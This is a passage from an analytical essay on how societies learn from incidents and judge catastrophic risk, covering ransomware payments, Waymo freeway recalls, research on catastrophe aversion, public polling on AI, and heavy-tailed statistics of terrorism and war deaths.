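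Ransom payments rose quickly and then levelled off. FinCEN (2025), the financial-crime unit of the US Treasury, received reports of about $2.4 billion in payments for the nine years to 2021 and more than $2.1 billion for the next three. Payments peaked in 2023, at about $1.1 billion across 1,512 incidents. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments worldwide, estimates in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) that payments fell from $892 million in 2024 to $820 million in 2025. It expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments. Gangs claimed 50 percent more victims in 2025 than in 2024.

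Whether more victims seem to be refusing to pay depends on how they are counted. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's figures for the share who paid as 78.9 percent in 2022, 63.8 percent in 2024 and 28.8 percent in 2025. If these figures all use the same count of victims, the number of payments fell by about a third in 2025. But gangs sometimes relist old victims or copy them from other gangs' lists, which makes the share look smaller than it is. In a survey by the security firm Sophos, 48 percent of organisations whose data had been encrypted had paid in 2026, close to the four-year average. I am more confident that payments fell, as Coveware and Chainalysis both found, than I am in the exact size of the fall.

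In 2025 police also shifted from pursuing individual gangs towards targeting the services that gangs share. In May, Europol, the FBI and others seized servers and made arrests in Operation Endgame, which targeted the malware that lets gangs into networks. Governments also imposed sanctions on companies that hosted the gangs' websites. Chainalysis finds that these measures raised the gangs' costs without greatly reducing the number of attacks. The price of access to a hacked network fell from about $1,427 to $439 between early 2023 and early 2026. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* counted 5.3 percent more victims than a year earlier, excluding one gang's mass campaigns, and Connolly (2026), in *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026*, reports new highs by the autumn.

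Insurance may also have helped the gangs. Trent (2026) argues in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* that insurers, recovery firms and quiet payments have turned extortion into a durable business. But insurers' security requirements make extortion harder, and we can't separate the two effects using payment totals.

Ransoms are also a poor measure of the damage. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 halted production in several countries and cost an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), roughly three times the total ransoms received that year by all the gangs Chainalysis tracks. Some campaigns hit many organisations at once. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes five campaigns in which the gang CL0P used a flaw in widely used business software to steal data from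 its users. The first, in 2021, affected more than 100 organisations, and Coveware estimates that close to a quarter of them paid. Each of these campaigns is one incident with many victims, so the harm from a ransomware incident is limited to one victim only when gangs attack organisations one at a time.

### Driverless cars

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, is a current example of trial and error with AI. It can learn from its cars' logs and update the whole fleet, so it should be able to correct failures quickly.

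Waymo's overall safety record is good. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, about 271 million miles. That implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. An independent study reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) counted crashes of all kinds over roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Deaths are too rare to compare with confidence, since at the national rate human drivers would have had only about three in 271 million miles.

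One fault, driving into closed sections of freeway, has been harder to remove. In April and May 2026 Waymo cars in Arizona and California drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. The company stopped its freeway rides in May. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It resumed freeway rides later in the year. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways on 11 November. It found that earlier fixes had not stopped the incursions, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then paused freeway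 rides in every city that had them. It also issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped at police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

The company says the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. California acted anyway, much earlier in the cycle than Congress did on cars in 1966. But the same fault came back within six months of a recall meant to fix it, even though the company had logs of every failure.

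Shared software also changes what counts as one incident. Like any other car, a single Waymo can harm only the people in or near it, but a bad update could put the same mistake into thousands of cars on the same day, and any resulting crashes would share a cause.

### Was it the small size of the harm that made learning possible?

Small incidents were not enough to make societies learn. About 1.5 million people had died on American roads by the end of 1966, nearly all in crashes that killed one or a few people, before federal law set any standard for cars. Most ransomware attacks are small, and they are more common than ever.

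People could find a cause even when incidents were rare. Investigators could explain why the Oklahoma City building fell down after one bombing, and Air India 182 was enough to show what was wrong with the way airlines handled luggage. Frequent incidents helped people measure how well a safety measure worked. Evans could measure the benefit of seat belts because thousands of similar crashes had happened, but nobody can say how many bombs baggage screening has stopped.

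The differences between the cases are better explained by who could see the cause and who could act on it. Progress was fastest where the evidence was public and one body could impose a correction, as with car design after 1966 and federal buildings after 1995. It stalled where the costs fell on people who could resist them, such as airlines and fertilizer sellers. Secrecy also slows progress, and ransomware victims often pay to keep the attack secret. Bombers and gangs change their methods in response to each correction, whereas a safer steering column keeps working.

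Still, because each incident did limited harm, the roads stayed open while people argued for decades, and the regulators, laboratories and records survived. A society can withstand a seventeen-year delay in starting to screen luggage if the worst incident in the meantime destroys one airliner. These cases can't show that bounded harm is necessary for learning, however, because the harm was bounded in all of them.

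### Who paid for the lessons?

About four million people died on American roads between 1900 and 2024. Drivers accepted some of the risk by driving, though most Americans could hardly avoid it. Passengers had less choice, and children and pedestrians had almost none.

The benefits have gone mostly to people inside cars. They buy the cars, so manufacturers have a reason to protect them, and belts and airbags do nothing for someone on foot. Between 2020 and 2025, according to TRIP, deaths of pedestrians and cyclists rose by 8 percent while total road deaths fell by 6 percent, so pedestrians and cyclists went from 18 to 21 percent of the deaths.

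People killed in bombings had not agreed to the risk. Passengers on Pan Am 103 could reasonably have assumed that the airlines had dealt with the problem that killed the passengers on Air India 182. Ransomware often harms others more than the organisation that decided how much to spend on security. An attack on the dialysis company DaVita exposed the records of almost 2.7 million patients, who had no part in choosing its defences. Smaller organisations also do worse than large ones. In the Sophos survey, 34 percent of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped an attack before the gang could encrypt their data or extort them, compared with 46 percent of those with 3,001 to 5,000.

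In 2026, mistakes by Waymo's cars endangered road workers in a closed lane and police officers standing in front of traffic. Unlike Waymo's passengers, these people had not chosen to take the risk, but the state that licenses Waymo was able to take the cars off the freeway before one of those mistakes killed somebody.

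## Do people object more to one large loss than to many small ones?

Chauncey Starr, a former reactor builder who was dean of engineering at UCLA, argued in 1969 that people hold risks that others impose on them to a much stricter standard than risks they choose. Nuclear engineers soon suspected that the public also objects more to one accident that kills a thousand people than to a thousand accidents that kill one each. Economists call this preference catastrophe aversion. People who have it will pay more to limit the harm from any one accident than the average number of lives saved would justify. The evidence for catastrophe aversion is weaker than the engineers supposed.

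### What people accept and what they dread

Starr inferred people's preferences from accident statistics instead of asking them, assuming that society had already reached a balance between risk and benefit that it found acceptable. He measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure. He measured the benefit of activities people choose, such as skiing and hunting, by what participants spent, and the benefit of those they cannot easily avoid, such as using electric power, by how much they contributed to people's income. At the same level of benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they chose than from those they could not easily avoid.

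The figure depends on Starr's assumption that people want the risks they have. But people may not know about a risk, or may have no practical alternative to it, as with driving, which Starr counted as voluntary. Critics who reworked his data got quite different curves.

Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) asked 76 people, recruited through the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, to rate thirty activities and technologies for benefit, for risk and for how much safer each would have to be to be acceptable. Participants thought many of the existing risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption. They also rated each item on nine characteristics, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether its effects are delayed and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Ratings of the nine characteristics were strongly correlated, so two underlying factors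 could summarize most of them.

Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, describes a larger study of 81 hazards that identified two main factors, "dread" and "unknown". A hazard scores high on dread if people feel they cannot control it, fear it instinctively, expect it to be fatal, think it could kill many at once and see its risks and benefits as unfairly shared. It scores high on unknown if it is new, its effects are invisible or delayed, and neither science nor the people exposed understand it well. Nuclear power scored high on both. In the earlier study, members of the League of Women Voters ranked it the riskiest of thirty items, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth and put motor vehicles first. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths, while the public's followed dread. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

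These ratings do not establish catastrophe aversion, because dread includes other characteristics besides the capacity to kill many people at once. Hazards with that capacity also tend to be ones that people cannot control, so the ratings cannot show whether people object to the potential for many deaths at once or to the lack of control.

### Accidents as signals

Some analysts proposed counting an accident with N deaths as N^α, with α greater than 1, to reflect the public's supposed dislike of large accidents. If α were 1.2, one accident with 100 deaths would count as much as 251 accidents with one death each. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued that no formula based on the number of deaths is adequate, because people also treat an accident as a signal of future trouble. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little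 disturbance outside their families, since people understand trains and know they sometimes crash. Three Mile Island killed nobody directly, but it made many people think reactors were less safe than the experts had told them.

On this account, a strong reaction to a small accident can be reasonable. A train wreck hardly changes the estimated chance of another, but one accident in a new technology with a short record can change the estimate a great deal. Trial and error should work this way. The reaction can also be harmful if people misjudge what the accident shows about the risk or respond to it badly.

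One such response followed the attacks of September 2001, when many Americans avoided flying and traffic on interstate highways rose. In each of the next twelve months, the number of fatal road crashes was above its average for the same month in 1996–2000. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) attributed about 1,500 extra road deaths to people driving to avoid the danger of flying, roughly six times the 246 passengers and crew who died on the four planes. The size of the effect is uncertain, because stress may have caused some of these deaths. Jenny Su and colleagues (2009) found that in the last three months of 2001 fatal crashes rose mainly in the Northeast, along with citations for driving drunk or drugged.

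Even if the estimate is right, it shows how people protect themselves after a shocking event. A traveller who switches to driving believes that flying has become more dangerous. That belief does not show whether the traveller would prefer society to have one crash with 200 deaths or 200 crashes with one death each.

### How a regulator's limit can build in catastrophe aversion

Many regulators of chemical plants and other hazardous sites use a frequency-number curve to decide how often large accidents may happen. An engineer lists the accidents a plant could have, estimates the yearly frequency and death toll of each, and plots, for every number N, the frequency F of accidents that kill N people or more. The regulator draws a limit on the same graph, usually of the form F = C/N^a. Because both axes are logarithmic, this limit is a straight line with slope −a. A plant passes if its whole curve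 stays below the line.

The Dutch limit for hazardous plants allows accidents with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years and has a slope of −2. Local authorities may exceed it if they give reasons. The table compares the Dutch limit with a line of slope −1 through the same point. Expected deaths are the number killed multiplied by the yearly frequency, as if the plant could have only that one kind of accident.

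| Deaths in the accident | Slope −1: highest frequency | Slope −1: expected deaths a year | Slope −2: highest frequency | Slope −2: expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 years | 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 years | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million years | 0.0001 | 1 in 10 million years | 0.00001 |

With a slope of −1, an accident ten times larger has to be ten times rarer, so the limit allows both sizes to cause the same number of deaths on average. With a slope of −2, it has to be a hundred times rarer, so the limit allows the larger accident to cause only a tenth as many. The Dutch rule uses a slope of −2, so it treats a death in the larger accident as ten times worse. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year, and analysts usually draw a line with a slope of −1 through that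 point.

Even with a line of slope −1, a plant can fail while causing fewer expected deaths than a plant that passes, because it fails if its curve crosses the line anywhere. Suppose the only accident one plant can have kills exactly 100 people and happens once in 500,000 years. This plant breaks the slope −1 limit in the table and causes 0.0002 expected deaths a year. A second plant, whose curve runs just under the line from 10 deaths to 1,000, passes, although it causes about 0.00056 expected deaths a year, nearly three times as many.

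In their review *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) object that such limits have little theoretical basis. Regulators who use them discard any option that exceeds the limit before comparing the costs and benefits of the rest, so they may discard the one that would have saved the most lives. That could be justified if the public objected more to one large accident than to many small ones, and the review collects the experiments that tested whether it does.

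### What people choose when researchers ask them

Rheinberger and Treich tabulate nineteen results from experiments in which people choose between policies as if they ran the government. Thirteen point to catastrophe acceptance, a preference for risking one large loss rather than many small ones. Three point to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed.

In a study of safety on the London Underground, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Twenty percent said yes, and 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse. When Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce single-death accidents or accidents with 300 deaths, more than 70 percent chose the single-death accidents. In a Swedish study of traffic safety, the public had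 the same preference, while public administrators split about evenly.

Rheinberger's study of road accidents found that disutility rose in proportion to the number of deaths raised to the power 0.84, so an accident with 100 deaths was judged about 48 times as bad as an accident with one. When asked follow-up questions, participants said that the authorities should answer for many small accidents, but they regarded rare large ones as random. Other people may be unable to feel the difference between 100 deaths and 1,000, an effect psychologists call numbing.

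The three results on the other side are related to either the dread ratings or official responsibility. In a study by Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues, participants asked about nuclear accidents paid attention to the size of the disaster and largely ignored its probability. Another study surveyed 22 senior French administrators responsible for local safety. In the third, most participants would sacrifice one person to spare 99 others a 1-in-100 risk each, but a later replication found the opposite.

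The overall tally is not very reliable, because every choice was hypothetical and the wording could reverse the answer. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. When the description gave the number saved, 72 percent chose the certain result. When it gave the number who would die, 78 percent chose the gamble. James Druckman later gave both numbers together, and 43 percent chose the certain result.

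Some of the evidence for catastrophe acceptance is also really about fairness. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked 53 people to divide scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone the same dose, leaving each islander with a 10 percent chance of dying, or give it all to the 50 northerners, leaving northerners with a 5 percent chance and southerners with a 15 percent chance. Both options lead to ten expected deaths. All but one participant chose to share equally, and the review counts this as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses make the number of deaths vary slightly more. The standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with the other option, a difference too small to notice. Participants' views of which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly.

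Most of the experiments also involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they provide little evidence about losses that a society might not survive. But Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, used scenarios of up to 200 million deaths and still found catastrophe acceptance.

### Fairness, equal deaths and the means of recovery

Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, proved in 1980 that the islanders' dilemma is general. If people's risks are independent and the expected number of deaths is fixed, then spreading the risk more evenly makes very high death tolls more likely. Two people are enough to show it:

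- If each has an independent 1-in-2 chance of dying, one death is expected, and there is a 1-in-4 chance that both die.
- If one is certain to die and the other is safe, one death is again expected, and both can never die.

The second arrangement prevents the double death by condemning one person. Regulators face a milder version of this trade-off when they build a dangerous plant far from any city, which lowers the highest possible death toll but leaves the risk with the few people who live nearby.

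Keeney's proof does not establish which goal should take priority, and the conflict depends on how people's risks are connected. If a coin toss decides which of two people dies, both goals are met, because their chances are equal and there is never more than one death. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extend the analysis to connected risks and find that the conflict remains as long as moving risk from the more exposed person to the less exposed one does not make their outcomes less closely linked.

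Many economists would count each death equally, whether people die together or separately. Standard cost-benefit analysis does this by multiplying the expected number of deaths by a fixed sum, which was about $8 million at the US Environmental Protection Agency when Rheinberger and Treich were writing. The argument for equal weighting is that a victim loses just as much in a car crash as in a plane crash, and that a government that pays extra to prevent large accidents will save fewer people for the same money. *The Social Mismanagement of Risk* (Linnerooth-Bayer, 1993) discusses the related charge that officials overreact to rare, conspicuous dangers and neglect cars, diet and smoking, and notes that most people who die prematurely do not die in collective disasters.

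However, a very large loss can destroy what the survivors need in order to recover. The US President and Vice President avoid flying together, even though flying separately doubles the chance that at least one of them dies, because the country needs one of them to survive. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the opposite advice to a family of four who must fly when one of four planes has a hidden defect. Each person's chance of dying is 1 in 4 either way, but if they fly together, nobody is left to grieve. In both cases, the decision depends on what the survivors would lose, not only on the number of deaths.

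Sunstein applies the same reasoning to whole countries. He compares a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die with the certainty that 200 people die. The expected toll is 200 in both cases, but he would deal with the first problem first, because losing about two-thirds of the US population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. Someone who counts every death equally can accept this, because a collapse could also lead to famine, disease and the loss of future generations. If those losses are counted, the first problem has the higher expected toll.

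This reply supports catastrophe aversion only for losses large enough to damage a society's ability to recover. No country loses that ability when an accident kills 100 people instead of 10, so the reply cannot justify the slope of the Dutch limit in that range. It does justify a very steep limit, or an absolute ceiling, as the possible loss approaches the size of the society. Between those extremes, someone has to estimate how much a society can lose and still recover, and that estimate cannot come from public preferences. Sunstein has argued that rich countries spend too much on some rare disasters that frighten people, and that people neglect others, such as climate change.

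### Is AI dreaded, unknown or both?

Polls in 2026 show widespread concern among Americans about AI, but they did not use Slovic's scales, so where AI falls on those scales is an inference. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with random samples. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, though wording affected the results, with 37 percent choosing the middle answer when the Pew Research Center offered one. In Pew's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

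There is fairly strong evidence that AI ranks high on dread. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 38 percent of adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and 35 percent were somewhat concerned, which matches the fear of mass death in Slovic's dread factor. People also care about control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults for the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, in which eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, as Slovic's work would predict for a dreaded hazard.

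These questions may overstate the dread. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that AI could "potentially" threaten human survival, and someone who thinks the chance is tiny can still answer "somewhat". It did not ask about pandemics or nuclear war for comparison. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Misuse can mean anything from a scam to an engineered epidemic, so the poll cannot show whether people object more to one large AI disaster than to many small harms.

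The evidence on the unknown factor is mixed. AI is new, and in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll a slight majority said it was developing faster than they had expected. But it is also familiar. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one in four adults use chatbots every day. Users can see many of a chatbot's mistakes immediately, whereas nobody has experience of the future systems that might threaten human survival. People may therefore rate chatbots and future systems as two hazards, the first fairly familiar and the second both dreaded and unknown.

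Politics also affects the answers. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, compared with 61 percent and 44 percent in 2026. Both groups saw the same three years of AI development, so the technology alone cannot explain the change among liberals.

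## Can past losses show how large the next one could be?

When losses are heavy-tailed, past losses are a poor guide to how large the next one could be, because the largest events matter most and the record contains few or none of them. Insurers, engineers and governments usually start from that record because people's dread of a hazard is only weakly related to how much damage it can do.

### The Pareto law

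The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto law, also known as a power law:

P(loss greater than x) = (m/x)^a, for any x of at least m

m is the size at which the law begins to hold, and a is the tail exponent. Suppose m is 10 deaths and a is 1.4. The chance that an event kills more than 100 people is then (10/100)^1.4, or about 1 in 25, and the chance that it kills more than 1,000 is about 1 in 630. Each tenfold increase in size makes an event about 25 times rarer (10^1.4).

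The average loss is a × m / (a − 1), which is 35 deaths in this example. The formula works only if a is above 1. To see why, sort the events into bands of 10 to 100 deaths, 100 to 1,000 deaths and so on. Events in each band are ten times as large as in the band below, but they are also rarer:

- If a is 1.4, they are 25 times rarer. Each band adds 0.4 times as much to the average as the band below it, and the total settles at 35.
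- If a is 1, they are ten times rarer. Each band adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit.
- If a is 0.5, they are about three times rarer. Each band adds about three times as much as the band below it.

The average is therefore infinite if a is 1 or less. The variance, a measure of spread, depends on the squares of the losses. These squares grow a hundredfold from band to band, so the variance is infinite if a is 2 or less.

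The average of past losses can mislead even when the true average is finite. In the example, events with more than 1,000 deaths account for 16 percent of the true average, but a record of 200 events has a 73 percent chance of containing none of them. Most such records understate the average, and the few that include a very large event overstate it. Corral (2024) points out in *Moments of undersampled distributions* that the observed average fluctuates wildly if the tail exponent is between 1 and 2, and keeps growing with more data if the exponent is below 1. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Nicholas Taleb treats the tail exponent as a steadier quantity to estimate than the average.

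Many papers report a different number, the density exponent. The density describes how common events of almost exactly size x are. It is proportional to 1/x^(a+1), so the tail exponent, a, is the density exponent minus 1. Someone who mistook a density exponent of 2.4 for a tail exponent would conclude that events of at least 10x are 250 times rarer than events of at least x, when they are only 25 times rarer.

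### How unusual was the attack of September 2001?

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied 9,101 deadly attacks worldwide since 1968. The average attack killed 4.35 people, and the largest, in New York in September 2001, killed 2,749. For attacks with at least 12 deaths, they found a density exponent of 2.38, which gives a tail exponent of about 1.4. This means that attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 25 times rarer. They concluded that the largest attacks follow the same statistical pattern as smaller ones.

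Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, then estimated how likely an attack on the scale of 2001 had been. They removed it from a list of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, which left a bombing with about 500 deaths as the largest. They drew 10,000 new lists at random from the old one, fitted a curve to the tail of each, and averaged the resulting chances of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths. A rough version of the sum is short:

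- Attacks with at least 10 deaths: about 1,000
- Chance that any one of them kills 2,749 or more: (10/2,749)^1.4 ≈ 0.00038
- Chance that at least one does: 1 − (1 − 0.00038)^1,000 ≈ 32 percent

The full method gave 30 percent, or 35 percent if the point where the tail begins could vary. But two other curves, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, fit about as well. Both eventually fall faster than a power law, but there are too few very large attacks to show whether their real frequencies do too. The forecasts in the table depend on how many deadly attacks happen each year.

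| Curve | Chance in 1968–2007 | Forecast for 2012–2021, 400 attacks a year | Forecast, 2,000 a year | Forecast, 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

No attack on that scale happened between 2012 and 2021. The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which killed 1,200 people, was the largest since 2001, according to Vision of Humanity (2024), publisher of a yearly terrorism index. One decade is not enough to tell which curve is right, because even under the 46 percent forecast, a decade without such an attack was slightly more likely than not.

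The journal printed several comments with the paper, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Mohler (2013) objected that medium-sized attacks dominate the fit. Fitting a separate line to the 43 deadliest bombings lowered the estimated chance of a bombing on the scale of the September 11 attacks from 37 percent to 4 percent. Mohler also asked whether an attack with knives or guns could kill 10,000 people, as the extended curve allows.

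Gill (2013) doubted that attacks since 1968 are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, because home-grown terrorism had declined in Western Europe and grown elsewhere. One attack can also change how often later ones occur. *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (2026) attributes most of the rise in terrorism deaths after 2001 to the insurgency that followed the invasion of Iraq.

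Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true probability. In two of six set-ups, intervals that should have contained it 90 percent of the time did so only 64 and 71 percent of the time. White (2013) gave a simpler warning about rare events. No US president had been assassinated by 1864, so a forecast based on the record would have been zero for the next forty years. Assassins then killed three of the ten presidents who served between 1865 and 1901. A forecaster in 1902 would have expected five more assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was one.

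The evidence supports the claim that an attack on the scale of 2001 was not a freak event, but it isn't enough to estimate the probability precisely. The exponent also can't be applied to other kinds of violence. *Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution* (2024) cites a survey of conflicts and terrorism worldwide in which the density exponent ranged from 1.37 to 5.21.

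### Wars and the ceiling on deaths

Wars between states have a much heavier tail than terrorist attacks. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) analysed 95 wars from 1823 to 2003 and found a density exponent of 1.53. This gives a tail exponent of 0.53, so wars at least ten times as deadly are only 3.4 times rarer, and the fitted distribution has an infinite average. If wars keep starting at the same rate and their sizes keep following this distribution, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43 percent per century.

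The record of past wars does not yet show whether the world has become more peaceful. Wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths began once every 6.2 years between 1823 and 1939, and once every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. But in simulations where the underlying risk never changes, most histories contain a period at least as quiet as the one after 1940. Clauset calculates that the quieter pattern would have to last about another hundred years before it was statistically significant evidence of a change. This test could not detect a moderate change, so one may still have happened.

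Escalation is a plausible cause of the heavy tail. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) found that a war's annual battle deaths are about as likely to grow tenfold from one year to the next as to shrink to a tenth. A few wars grow several times in a row and become enormous. Very large civil wars tend to subside, but wars between states remain at risk of escalating further.

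Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts over two thousand years, with death tolls scaled to the 2015 population. They found a tail exponent of about 0.63, which implies an infinite average. The true average must be finite, because a war cannot kill more people than there are, but no conflict had killed more than 19 percent of humanity, so the data look as if they had no upper limit. To include the limit, they transformed the death tolls so that those close to the world population, then 7.2 billion, moved towards infinity, while smaller ones hardly changed. They fitted a Pareto tail to the transformed numbers and converted the result back. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, this gave a "shadow mean" of 36.9 million deaths, about twice the recorded average of 17.7 million.

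Corral objects that the choice of stretch is arbitrary. He applied various ceilings to 72 historical epidemics with a tail exponent of 0.62. Depending on how the curve approached its ceiling, the average for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths ranged from 2.7 million to 29.9 million. The average in the historical record was 14 million, so the method can't show whether that figure is too low or too high. Most of the curves differ noticeably only above about a billion deaths, and a list of 72 epidemics has about a 1 percent chance of including one that large. Deaths can't exceed the human population, but that ceiling is too high to make the harm bounded in the sense used here.

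### The dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that heavy tails can break cost-benefit analysis, and called the result the dismal theorem. His main example was climate change, where limited evidence leaves a heavy tail of possible warming.

The argument compares how valuable money becomes in a disaster with how unlikely the disaster is. Economists assume that an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. In one common version, an extra dollar becomes worth four times as much each time consumption halves. Suppose each further halving is less likely than the one before. If it is less than a quarter as likely, the expected value of a dollar set aside for the future is finite. If it is at least a quarter as likely, each halving adds at least as much to the expected value as the previous one, and the total is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that a society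 should give up almost everything it has today to insure against collapse.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of a dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If consumption has a floor, even a very low one, the sum is finite. He also thought the conclusion unrealistic, since people do not pay unlimited amounts to avoid tiny risks of disaster.

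Nordhaus is right that Weitzman's theorem does not justify unlimited spending. Weitzman himself capped the loss, and the amount worth paying to avoid it grows without limit as the cap rises. But that amount then depends heavily on the chosen cap on losses or floor on consumption, and past losses cannot show where to set either one.

### Losses that end the record

A society can keep improving its estimates of possible losses until one occurs that it cannot survive. If every trial of a technology has the same independent chance p of causing such a loss, the chance of surviving n trials is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent.

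The average gain can hide the risk of ruin. Suppose that each trial has a 0.1 percent chance of destroying a society and otherwise makes it 1 percent richer. A single trial looks attractive because expected wealth rises by 0.9 percent. After 1,000 trials, expected wealth is about 7,700 times its starting value, but this average comes from a 37 percent chance of being about 21,000 times richer and a 63 percent chance of having nothing. With more trials, the average keeps rising while the chance of survival approaches zero.

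The long-run prospects are much better if the risk of an unsurvivable loss falls as people learn. If the risk starts at 0.001 and halves with each trial, the total risk over any number of trials stays below 0.002. But people have to learn from something other than an unsurvivable loss.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the risk after a clean record, like technology B's in the earlier example. If p, the risk per trial, is about 3/n, the chance of n trials without a disaster is about 5 percent, so a clean record of n trials rules out only risks above about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 clean trials, the risk could still be 0.003 per trial, which would mean a 95 percent chance of disaster in the next 1,000. By the same calculation, the eighty-one years without a nuclear war since 1945 rule out only yearly risks above about 3.7 percent.

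If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on its probability per trial, at about 95% confidence. Other knowledge can lower that limit, as physics did for the feared possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

### Do survivors see a biased record?

The 3/n rule assumes that any past disaster would appear in the record. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this fails for disasters that could kill everyone, because only survivors can look back. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Among the possible histories in which people survive, only 0.05 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 9 percent, include an eruption. Survivors who took 9 percent as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by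 a factor of 5.5.

In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom estimated how often cosmic disasters destroy whole planets. They could not rely on Earth's survival as evidence, because any observer must live on a planet that has survived, so they used the time of Earth's formation instead. If such disasters were frequent, nearly all civilisations would have arisen earlier than ours, on planets that had not yet had time to be hit. Because Earth formed relatively late, they concluded that these disasters happen at most about once in a billion years.

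Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival is evidence that the risk is low, and that this cancels the bias. To illustrate with an invented example, the chance of an eruption is 50 percent on each of 1,000 dangerous planets and 5 percent on each of 1,000 safer ones. In both groups, people survive one eruption in ten.

| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
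| No eruption | 500 | 950 |
| Eruption, people survive | 50 | 5 |
| Eruption, nobody survives | 450 | 45 |

People who find no eruption in their past are on a safer planet in 950 of 1,450 cases, or 66 percent. The first row would be the same if eruptions were harmless, so their deadliness does not change what people can infer from a clean record.

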